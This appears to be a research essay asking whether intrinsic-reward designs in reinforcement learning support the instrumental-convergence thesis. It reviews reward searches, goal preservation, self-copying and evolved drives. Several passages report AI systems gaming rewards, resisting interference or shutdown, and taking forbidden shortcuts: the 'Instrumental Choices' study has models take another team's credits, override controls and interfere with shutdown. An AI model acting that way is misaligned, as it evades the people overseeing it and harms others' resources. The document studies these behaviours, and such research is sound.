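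Zheng and colleagues then put the objects in boxes that the agent could open only after picking up a key. The key itself gave no task reward, but the network learned to reward the agent for getting it. Agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box. When the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the network began to penalise the agent's usual choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt.

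The learned rewards also worked for agents with different controls, extra movements or another learning algorithm. This suggests that the rewards contained some information about what was worth doing in these worlds, not just how one kind of agent should move.

However, an agent can learn to explore in this way without an intrinsic reward. Zheng and colleagues used a method called RL² to train a policy with a memory to maximise task reward over a whole lifetime. It explored only because the information it gained led to more task reward later. It did better than the agents with learned rewards, mainly because it had already learned how to move around before each lifetime began, but it did poorly when the researchers swapped its controls.

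### A search over innate drives

In 2020, Ferran Alet and colleagues searched for complete curiosity algorithms, represented as programs, and found two that matched or beat published ones in very different domains (Metoyer, 2026, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*). This suggests that some forms of curiosity are widely useful. But the search was only for curiosity algorithms, so it couldn't show whether a reward for something else would have worked better.

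Metoyer searched over four drives, using the same homeostatic form of reward as in the earlier experiment with a reset button. The agent had needs that it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or changing the state of a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate at which it grew back, which gave twelve parameters in total. The weights could be negative, so the search could also have selected penalties for these events.

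One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other generated 120 with CMA-ES, an algorithm that repeatedly draws new candidates near the best ones so far. Training each candidate three times on each of two tasks took 1,440 runs. Retesting the three best from each search took another 120, for a total of 1,560.

Metoyer then tested the winning reward from each search on these two tasks and on a new one, KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key in a side room and open a locked door. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, which Metoyer calls the learning-curve area.

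| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Winner of the CMA-ES search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searched rewards helped on KeyCorridor, a task not used in the search, but the hand-designed reward did much better. Agents with it solved the task in all 20 runs, compared with 4 of 20 for the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer had tailored the hand-designed reward to this task by counting only keys as objects to pick up and only the locked door as a door to open. On UnlockPickup, where it counted any object and any door, it did worse than either searched reward.

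Metoyer suggests an explanation for the difference on KeyCorridor. The CMA-ES reward was given only for the first door that the agent opened or closed in each episode, and KeyCorridor has several doors. The agent could get this reward at another door and then have no extra reason to reach the locked one. The hand-designed reward also differed in that it let the need to open the door keep growing, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

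The weights of a winning reward are a risky guide to which behaviours are useful. The CMA-ES reward gave 0.24 for the first drop in an episode, more than the 0.16 for the first pickup or the 0.10 for the first door. Yet among the randomly drawn candidates, those that rewarded drops scored lower on average than those that penalised them. The evidence was clearer for pickups and doors, where rewards did better than penalties in both searches.

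The search was also fairly easy. Metoyer suggests that success may have depended mostly on four choices: whether to reward pickups, whether to reward doors, and, for each, whether to reward it only once. If so, one in 16 random candidates would have all four right, or about seven of the 120.

Finally, Metoyer retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey and gave them an action, unavailable during the search, that reset all four needs to zero. The mean learning-curve area was 0.829 without this action and 0.136 with it, below the 0.286 for agents with no intrinsic reward. The agents' average return from their needs rose only from 0.592 to 0.637, so they gained little from the reset but mostly stopped solving the task. The search had selected a reward in a setting where agents could relieve their needs only by acting on the world, so it did not favour rewards that would still work when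 agents could reset their needs directly.

### Which goals the searches could find

In these searches, people still chose the candidate rewards and the test worlds. Both choices limited which convergent goals could appear.

| Convergent goal | Related rewards that searches found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Untried actions, unvisited places and objects of uncertain value | One search favoured avoiding places that the agent couldn't predict |
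| Acquiring resources | Drinking water and fetching a key | Agents had little or no use for a stockpile |
| Self-improvement | Opening empty boxes, which gave the agent practice | Agents could not change how they learned |
| Self-preservation | None | Agents usually had no way to shorten or extend their lives |
| Preserving goals | None | Agents could not edit their reward functions |

We can therefore conclude very little from the absence of a reward for survival. Thirst stopped the agent in the grid from eating but never killed it. Every agent lived for 75,000 steps, so a bonus for staying alive would have been the same for all of them.

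Death matters in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), which simulates a population whose members are born and die. The rewards that evolved were for food and movement, not for survival itself. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarce and its location changed from time to time. When there was too much food, evolution stopped.

None of the hand-specified candidate sets included empowerment or learning progress. Zheng and colleagues' network could in principle have learned something like either, since it had access to the agent's whole history, but doing so may have helped little in their small worlds.

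Most of the searches also kept the measure of success the same and changed only the surroundings. For example, Singh and colleagues' agents always needed to eat, wherever the food was. Their results show that water and open boxes were useful in many situations, but not that they would help with many different final goals. Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness across goals by changing which objects were valuable.

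The researchers also designed their worlds to favour certain behaviour. Singh and colleagues chose how quickly an open box closed so that an agent would get more food by running between the two boxes than by waiting at one. The best reward their search found led agents to run between the boxes.

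## Convergent goals that intrinsic rewards leave out

The automated searches could not have found a reward for preserving goals, and designers who write rewards by hand have also mostly ignored several of Omohundro's and Bostrom's convergent goals. No established intrinsic reward exists for acquiring resources without limit, improving technology, making copies of oneself, preserving one's goals or preventing interference. Each of these goals does have a similar reward, though, and the one for making copies is close enough to count as an exception.

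| Convergent goal | Nearest reward | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited resources | Points for collecting items in a game | People list the items that count, and the game restarts |
| Better technology | Penalties for time, energy or length | The agent gains by using less of one input, however it does so |
| Copies of oneself | Reward for living agents with the same genes | The genes need not determine how an agent behaves |
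| Preserving goals | Reward for keeping the original code | It exists only in theory |
| Preventing interference | Survival bonuses and empowerment | Resistance to people is a side effect |

### Resources and technology

Agents in games often earn points for collecting things, as Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent did in Minecraft. But people chose which items counted, and each attempt lasted only a few minutes.

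A reward for resources in general would have to cover anything the agent could use. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would have reason to collect resources far beyond it, since it could use them to build defences and calculate better ways of running the planet. Once it can build self-copying space probes, a single launch could be enough to start collecting those resources.

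An agent that discounts the future can still have reason to keep expanding. Distant resources are worth almost nothing to it now, but Bostrom points out that the resources it must use to get them are discounted by the same factor. Suppose launching a probe uses 1 unit and brings in 3 units one step later, and the discount factor is 0.9. Launching it now is worth 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. Launching it 100 steps from now is worth 1.7 × 0.9^100, or about 0.00005, which is still positive. The agent would stop only if expansion took too many resources or rivals had already taken everything.

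The rewards closest to the goal of better technology are penalties for using up inputs. Designers penalize game agents for each step, robots for the energy they use, and reasoning models for the length of their answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, a model gets 0.6 for a correct answer of 4,000 tokens and 0.9 for one of 1,000. The penalty covers only the input that the designer chose to count. The model also gains the same 0.3 whether it found a better method or skipped a check and happened to be right.

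A reward for better technology would be hard to write without considering the agent's other goals. Bostrom's example is the mechanised loom, which made cloth production more efficient but threatened to make handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose it. To say whether a technology is better, a designer has to specify which outputs matter, and then an ordinary task reward with a penalty for using inputs is enough.

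### Copies

Omohundro expects systems to copy themselves because losing one copy would then matter less and several copies may achieve more than one could. He adds that each copy would usually still protect itself, since it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

*Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes a network trained directly to copy itself. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code, and this network learned to output its own weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such a network doesn't fully replicate itself, because it depends on outside machinery for both training and copying. The network also has no environment in which a copy could help or harm it.

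Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to rewarding an agent for reproducing. Each of their agents carries a list of genes. At every step, a living agent receives

reward = Σ over all living agents of (the share of genes they have in common).

An agent gets a reward of 1 for itself. If a relative shares half its genes and a stranger shares a quarter, its total reward is 1.75. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the discounted number of its genes that will survive in others.

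The researchers put agents with this reward in a grid world where they had to eat to stay alive, could attack their neighbours, and could reproduce once they had stored enough food. In the simpler version, each child was genetically identical to its parent. The agents first learned to survive and attack everyone they met. As they got better at gathering food, they began to reproduce, and later learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food.

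A survival bonus would discourage this sacrifice, but a reward for copies can favour it. Suppose an old agent has five steps left to live and the discount factor is 0.9. Its own survival is worth 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴, or about 4.1. If its food would let one more identical relative live for 20 steps, the relative's survival is worth about 8.8.

The reward did not include food, so the agents gathered it only as a means to survival and reproduction. However, the reward counted genes, not policies. In the simpler version, agents with the same genes also used the same policy, so counting genes also counted policies. In a version with sexual reproduction, one policy controlled every agent, whatever its genes.

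Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, used a similar reward, in which each agent also receives a share of the others' payoffs, weighted by the fraction of genes they share. Suppose helping lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If they share three-quarters of their genes, helping raises the agent's reward by −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, so it should help. The agents learned to cooperate in roughly the cases where this sum was positive. These were simple network games in which no agents were born or died, and the researchers leave rewards for births and surviving relatives to future work.

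### Goals and interference

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines an idealised agent that gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. The agent would preserve its goals, because they are part of its code, and would try to prevent anyone else from editing it. This makes its utility function the nearest thing to a reward for resisting interference.

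Ring and Orseau argue that this agent would stop exploring in some environments. If it comes to suspect that an action will make its code disappear for a step, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed. It would also refuse a rewrite that only made it run faster.

Survival bonuses and empowerment also give an agent some reason to resist being disabled, but these rewards don't distinguish between an engineer with a good reason to switch the agent off and a hazard such as a pool of lava. No one seems to have trained an agent with a reward specifically for stopping people from correcting it or shutting it down.

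An agent may not need a special reward to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it should do so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.6 per step from playing chess, its discount factor is 0.9, and it would stop playing after the change.

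| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its present utility function, ignoring how the change will affect its behaviour | 6 | 6 |
| By its present utility function, predicting how the change will affect its behaviour | 6 | 0 |

Only the last agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for such an agent leaves its goals essentially unchanged. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved only that at least one optimal policy does this. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to punish self-modification, and that punishing it could be counterproductive because some modifications are useful.

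### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

The proof assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. It distinguishes means-rationality, choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments rely only on means-rationality, and the paper argues that an agent can drop a goal without ever violating means-rationality.

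In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. Since she no longer has the goal when the cake is offered, she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied with a simplified version of another example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that if she doesn't press the button, she is irrational at the moment she makes that choice, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to press the button to get one.

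The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that giving up the means to a goal is normally irrational, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself. It argues that by the time Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it is no longer her goal. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in rejecting the necessary means, not in the later failure, so the timing of the failure doesn't matter.

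Other readers compared the argument to a description of a short-sighted agent. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only those ten paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make should avoid the change. Southan, who wrote the paper with Ward and Semler, replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness, because an agent may foresee that it will make no more paperclips and still regard this as irrelevant, since it will no longer have that goal.

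Such an agent is difficult to specify mathematically. One reader pointed out that if an agent judges each future step by the goal it will have then, it should immediately give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, which is the problem with the first version of the chess program. Southan's agent is supposed to have no reason to choose easy goals either, but the reader knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

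Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He denies only that abandoning it is irrational. If he is right, the first half of Bostrom's thesis still holds for goal preservation, but we can't infer from instrumental rationality alone that agents will protect their goals. He allows that they might protect them for other reasons, such as resembling people who care about what happens after their values change.

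The critic's reply seems persuasive for any agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on its present goal. Pressing the button raises the chance of a blue wall from 0 to 1, and a blue wall is what Marian wants when she chooses. But an agent can be capable without choosing this way. People sometimes change their goals willingly, as in Bostrom's example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake.

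### Why these rewards are missing

Intrinsic rewards leave out some convergent goals because Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic motivation excludes any reward that depends on what a signal means. A robot can't tell from patterns in its sensor readings that one object is money and another is a pebble, or that a hand reaching for its switch belongs to an engineer. The definition therefore rules out rewards for acquiring resources, improving technology and resisting interference.

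The definition doesn't explain the lack of rewards for copies and goals as well. Abrantes and colleagues' reward compares lists of genes, and Ring and Orseau's agent compares its code with an earlier version. Neither comparison depends on what the genes or the code mean, although the designer has to know which data to compare. The definition also explains only why researchers don't call certain rewards intrinsic, not why they wouldn't build them. Researchers have built rewards for energy, which the definition also excludes.

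Training in short episodes is a better explanation for the lack of rewards for resources and technology. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and an agent could spend 150 steps making a tool that reduces this to 40. If the world restarts after every task, making the tool is always a waste of time. If the agent has ten tasks to do before a restart, the tool reduces the total from 1,000 steps to 550. Stockpiles and copies of the agent are also useless just before a restart, because the restart erases them. Abrantes and colleagues calculated rewards as if their episodes never ended, and their agents learned to pass food on to the next generation, which is consistent with this explanation.

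Longer episodes would not have led to a reward for preserving goals, because most agents have no way to change their goals. As Ring and Orseau note, researchers usually treat an agent as if it were outside its environment. An agent that can only move left or right can't reach its own code or reward function, so it would get the same bonus for leaving them alone whatever it did, and would learn nothing from it. The same applies to rewards for copying itself and, if nobody in the environment can switch the agent off, for avoiding interference. This explanation is weaker for newer systems, such as the programming agents that edited their own code in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments.

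Designers also have practical reasons to leave out some of these goals. They often need to correct a reward or stop a training run, so an agent that protected its goals or prevented interference would make their work harder. An agent that acquired resources or copied itself without limit could harm other people. Ellis and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn against rewarding an assistant for its own empowerment. Technology was more likely left out because a separate reward for it would add little to a task reward that penalizes the use of time or energy. Researchers rarely discuss rewards they decided not to build, so it is difficult to check how much these reasons influenced them.

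### Whether leaving a goal out keeps it out

An agent can pursue something for its own sake even though its designers intended that thing only as a means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings. The same paper expresses doubt that more capable systems would make such mistakes. When asked about collecting keys without opening chests, GPT-4o replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game.

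An agent can also pursue a goal it isn't rewarded for because doing so helps it get reward. Ring and Orseau consider an ideal reinforcement-learning agent that can control its own inputs and set its reward to the maximum. After that, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, this agent would behave exactly like their survival agent, even though it isn't rewarded for surviving. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent would mostly avoid tampering with its inputs, because it would learn less from observations it had made up.

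Language models provide more practical evidence. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave several versions of the model Qwen3 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-copying and monitoring. Each prompt ended by either encouraging the model to preserve its ability to finish the task or prohibiting deception, copying and resistance to shutdown. A second language model then judged the answers.

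The larger instruction-trained model gave instrumental answers 82% of the time with the first ending and 3% with the second. The version without instruction training gave them 60% and 25% of the time. The choice of ending therefore had a large effect, but Hoscilowicz did not report how the models behaved with neither ending. The scenarios also tested only what the models wrote, not what they did with access to real controls.

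*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the actions of ten language models in seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget was running out, and the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, it could override maintenance controls or interfere with the shutdown of the machine it was using. The prompts never suggested the shortcut, and in most versions the rules prohibited it.

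The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. The researchers changed one feature of the tasks at a time to see what affected the rate.

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure no longer works | +15.7 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
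| Rules become vague | +4.8 |
| Prompt describes success as critical | 0.0 |
| Permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

The last result is the best evidence that the models took shortcuts as a means to an end. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, but the models almost never took it when it had no use. The run records also fit this explanation. In 74 of the 83 cases where an audit confirmed that the shortcut served the task, the model had tried the official procedure first. In one version of the budget task, the permitted savings fell 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

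Some of the shortcuts don't strictly correspond to convergent goals, and a model that takes credits to keep a service running might not take them if it had a different final goal. But 73 of the 86 cases came from three tasks that involved taking another team's resources, overriding controls or resisting shutdown. These behaviors closely resemble two of the goals that designers have left out of intrinsic rewards.

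The researchers then blocked the official procedure and repeated these three tasks with the two Gemini models. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, the number fell to 4. A reminder of the rules had the same effect.

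## Whether the designers' choices corroborate instrumental convergence

Reinforcement-learning researchers looked for rewards that would help with tasks nobody had specified yet, and most of them chose information, competence or control. We could reasonably infer that these are useful for many tasks, even if we never saw an agent use them.

Omohundro and Bostrom expected the things these intrinsic rewards encourage to help with most goals. The researchers who designed the rewards were not trying to predict what advanced AI would do, and some of their work came before Omohundro's and Bostrom's. Jacob Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that Klyubin and colleagues argued for empowerment in 2005, before Omohundro's paper. Klyubin and colleagues observed that sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach places where it can reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice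 of mates, and money gives a person more options, and they wanted a formula for what these cases had in common.

The intrinsic rewards also worked, at least sometimes. With no reward for the task itself, agents learned to dodge enemies in Super Mario Bros., to walk, and to protect themselves from lava.

### Which claim the overlap could support

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

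- *Goal Realization*: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid, but very few want to rule the world, and expecting to fail is only part of the reason.

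The overlap between the two lists is mainly evidence about Goal Realization. A designer who rewards an agent for gaining information has judged that the information will be useful, and if the agent then does better at its task, the judgement was right for that task. The overlap supports Goal Pursuit only indirectly, because agents have more reason to pursue useful things.

This evidence provides even less support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents in these experiments had no way to disempower anyone, and most had only one or two rewards. We can't infer from an agent rewarded only for novelty how an agent with many values would weigh power against harm to others.

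The designers' choices avoid one of Thorstad's objections to the power theorems. The theorems count the possible ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, and he objects that an assignment can be possible without being one an agent could easily have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers could be swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the swapped values. Designers chose rewards for tasks they actually wanted agents to do, although those tasks are not a random sample of possible goals.

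### Other explanations for the overlap

The designers may instead have chosen similar rewards because they borrowed from psychology. Oudeyer and Kaplan based their definition of intrinsic motivation on Berlyne's work, rewards for competence resemble White's motive towards competence, and Lintunen and colleagues drew on Deci and Ryan's theory. If the designers all took their ideas from the same body of psychology, we would learn little from their agreement beyond what that psychology already proposed.

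Borrowing can explain why researchers tried these rewards, but not why the rewards worked in video games. Their success there may be due to the choice of benchmarks. Researchers usually add a novelty bonus when a task's reward is rare, so they tested the bonuses largely on tasks that require exploration. When Taïga and colleagues tested them on a wider range of Atari games, the bonuses mostly failed to help.

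Researchers may also publish a bonus that works and abandon one that doesn't. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose a reward for something generally useful has a 50% chance of helping on any given benchmark, while a reward for something less useful has a 20% chance. Success on a single benchmark chosen in advance is then 2.5 times as likely for the useful reward. But if researchers try ten benchmarks and report only that at least one worked, the chances of such a report are 99.9% and 89.3%, so it is only 1.12 times as likely for the useful reward. Nobody knows how many failed bonuses went unpublished, although some failures, such as Metoyer's, have been published.

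Another possibility is that the designers made the same argument as Omohundro and Bostrom. Klyubin and colleagues reasoned that an organism with more options can cope with more situations. If two groups find the same argument convincing, that is some evidence for it, but much weaker evidence than a test of its conclusion.

### How much the overlap changes the odds

We can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

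odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Suppose the chance that designers would choose a reward resembling one of the convergent goals is 0.9 if Goal Realization is true, and still 0.6 if it is false, because of the other explanations. Learning that they chose such a reward then raises the odds of Goal Realization by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Someone who started at 50% should move to 60%.

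Applying this factor three times, once each for information, competence and control, is right only if the three choices were independent. If they all came from one source, and the designers would have made either all three or none, the factor should be applied once.

| How the three choices are related | Factor | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.4 | 77% |
| Equally likely to be independent or to have one source | 2.0 | 67% |
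| One source | 1.5 | 60% |

The three families are not independent. *MetaCURE* (2020) describes its reward as "empowerment-driven", says the aim is to maximise information gain about the current task, and measures that gain by differences in prediction error. Counting this reward under both information and control would be a mistake.

On the other hand, the three don't all come from psychology. *Thompson sampling*, a statistical method from 1933 that predates Berlyne's and White's work, makes an agent try uncertain options without rewarding it for curiosity. The agent draws a random guess at each option's reward from its current beliefs, then takes the option with the highest guess. An option it knows little about will sometimes get a high guess, so the agent keeps trying it until it knows better. Ramsey and Good also derived the value of information from decision theory. The middle row of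 the table therefore seems about right, though the 0.9 and 0.6 are only guesses.

The goals that designers left out should lower the odds of Goal Realization again, but only slightly, since short episodes would explain many of the omissions whether or not it is true. If the chance of these omissions is 0.7 when Goal Realization is true and 0.8 when it is false, they multiply the odds by 0.875. Starting from even odds, combining this with the factor of 2.0 gives odds of 1.75 to 1, or a probability of about 64%.

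A fairly large change in our confidence in Goal Realization has only a small effect on our confidence in Goal Pursuit. Suppose Goal Pursuit has a 50% chance of being true if Goal Realization is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the probability of Goal Realization rises from 50% to 64%, the probability of Goal Pursuit rises from 30% to about 36%.

### Why the learners needed bonuses

The success of curiosity bonuses also provides some evidence against Goal Pursuit. If ordinary learning agents had learned the value of information without a bonus, designers would have had little reason to add one. Lidayan and colleagues likewise think these bonuses are popular because common learning algorithms underestimate the value of information.

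This is consistent with Bostrom's prediction, which he restricted to intelligent agents. Sorg and colleagues' agents needed no novelty bonus once they could plan far enough ahead, as he would expect. But when a bonus helps a agent, the information was probably useful and the agent was probably not already seeking enough of it. That supports the claim that information is useful, but not the claim that agents will seek it without a bonus.

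An agent can in principle learn to value information from task reward alone, but *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. The agent can't tell whether exploring is worthwhile until it knows how to use what it finds, and it can't learn to use information it never collects.

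For example, suppose the agent with two boxes loses 0.1 by inspecting them before it chooses. An agent that guesses gets 0.5 on average. If it starts to inspect but still guesses, it gets 0.4, so training discourages inspection. If it learns to follow the results of an inspection but never inspects, it still gets 0.5, so training doesn't encourage that either. The agent gets 0.9 only if it inspects the boxes and follows the results.

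*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that the best existing methods for maximising reward over a series of attempts got stuck in this way when exploring meant giving up early reward. It instead trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. Liu and colleagues' method also separates the two, but it identifies which information the task requires and then trains the agent to recover only that. Their objective is therefore much closer to the value of information than a general curiosity bonus is, though the designers still had to supply that objective.

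### Agents that explored without a bonus

Agents that seek information without being rewarded for it would be better evidence for Goal Pursuit. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) looked for this behavior in Llama 3.2 3B, a language model they trained only on task reward. They compare such an agent to a child playing hide-and-seek who checks unfamiliar places because knowing them will help her win later rounds.

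In one task, the model chose between three levers with different chances of paying out. In another, it crossed a small icy grid with holes in it and got more reward for reaching the goal sooner. The levers or grid stayed the same for a random number of attempts, then changed. The researchers varied the average number of attempts and scaled the results so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent that already knows what to do scores 1.

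| Average attempts before the task changed | Model, levers | Thompson sampling, levers | Model, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

The model also needed enough memory. On the levers, its score fell from 0.547 to −0.052 when the researchers cut its memory from 64 tokens to 32. On the grid, where attempts take longer, it fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

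Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges when tasks recur and the agent can remember them, and disappears otherwise. The model's high scores are good evidence that it learned to explore, but its low scores don't show that it stopped exploring. When the levers changed after every attempt, information was useless, so the model would have scored low whether or not it explored. Thompson sampling, which is designed to explore, also did no better than chance in that version.

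Another result complicates the comparison with instrumental goals. Rentschler and Roberts trained a version of the model that gave no weight to reward in later attempts. It did about as well on the levers as the original, although its training gave it no incentive to give up immediate reward for information it could use later. They suggest, but haven't established, that its behavior accidentally resembled Thompson sampling because its estimates of each lever's reward varied somewhat randomly when it had little experience. On the grid, ignoring later attempts reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408, so the original model seems to have explored there partly for the sake of later reward.

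Rentschler and Roberts also trained the model on records of random actions, so it never had to find rewards by its own exploration during training. This removes much of the problem that curiosity bonuses are meant to solve. After training, the model still sometimes failed to find the goal or wasted time walking into walls.

### Whether curiosity or empowerment comes first

If an agent with one intrinsic reward would pursue what the others reward as a means of getting its own, then designers who chose different rewards may have made much the same choice. Cannell and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have debated whether this is true of curiosity and empowerment.

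Cannell thinks empowerment is more fundamental than curiosity. A new agent can't predict what its actions will do, so it can't steer towards positions where it has more control. It first has to learn how its own body and the world work, which makes curiosity a means to empowerment. In his summary, intelligent agents "first seek to be surprised, then to control, and finally to exploit".

In an online discussion with Cannell, Byrnes took the opposite view, that a designer could leave out a reward for empowerment because a curious agent could work out that control would help it learn more. He was more worried that curiosity has no direction. A curious agent might study the arrangement of pebbles forever, so he would add a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell replied that a reward for control would avoid this sort of trap.

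Both derivations require an agent that can recognize what its reward depends on. Pathak's agent learned to dodge enemies while seeking novelty, which is a modest example of curiosity leading to self-protection. The empowerment-seeking agents in the block world provide no such support for Cannell, because they already had an exact model of the world and had nothing to learn. An agent that seeks empowerment also has little reason to explore unless it looks far enough ahead to see past a local peak in empowerment.

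### What natural selection built in

Natural selection is a useful comparison because its results weren't influenced by psychology research, the choice of benchmarks or selective publication. Like the designers' agents, animals also had to cope with situations they hadn't yet met.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that evolution did not give us a general drive for empowerment. People do stay healthy, make allies, gain status, learn skills and save money, as a clear-thinking person would to increase her own power. But they also have sex, raise children and help relatives, which serve reproduction more than power. Byrnes adds that a baby couldn't possibly calculate which actions will give it more options in later life.

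Byrnes thinks evolution built in many simpler drives that together approximate a drive for empowerment. Fear of heights is one, because falling off a cliff tends to reduce a person's options. A vengeful temper may be another, since it discourages others from causing trouble, even if the vengeful person doesn't know this. By contrast, Byrnes says he likes having money because he has learned from experience that it gets him other things he likes.

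Cannell disagrees about how much is innate. He thinks infants learn mainly from prediction, the value of information and a general drive for control, and that the desire for status comes from this. A child discovers that her parents' beliefs strongly affect what happens to her, so she tries to influence those beliefs just as she tries to control her limbs. He does mostly agree with Byrnes that curiosity is innate.

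This matters for Goal Pursuit because innate and learned drives are evidence for different things. If evolution built in a fear of heights, avoiding falls was useful to our ancestors. If people learn to want money because of what it buys, at least one kind of intelligent agent pursues a convergent goal as a means.

Curiosity seems to be a case of the first kind. An agent that reasons well about its goals doesn't need a separate drive for information, but humans have one, and seek facts even when they have no other use for them. A plausible explanation is that curiosity evolved over a very long time in animals that could learn from reward but couldn't plan far ahead, so a liking for new things had to substitute for foresight. Humans inherited this liking and later became much better at planning.

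Evolution is therefore good evidence that information was useful in many situations. It is weaker evidence that information helps with many final goals, because natural selection favoured only reproductive success. The bacterium looking for sugar and the chimpanzee seeking status live in very different circumstances, but both behaviours spread because they led to more descendants. Byrnes adds that we could describe fear of heights equally well as an approximation to reproductive success, in which case empowerment explains nothing extra.

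### Observations that would separate the explanations

To test whether benchmarks and unpublished failures account for the overlap, researchers could build a set of worlds and draw many goals at random in each, before anyone had tried a bonus on them. They could then compare rewards for information, competence and control with rewards for things on neither list, such as symmetry or standing still, and publish every result. In the earlier example, a reward for something generally useful would help on about 50 of 100 tasks, and a reward for something else on about 20. Counts like these would distinguish the two kinds of reward much better than a single reported success. But the results would still depend on how the researchers drew the goals, as POWER does.

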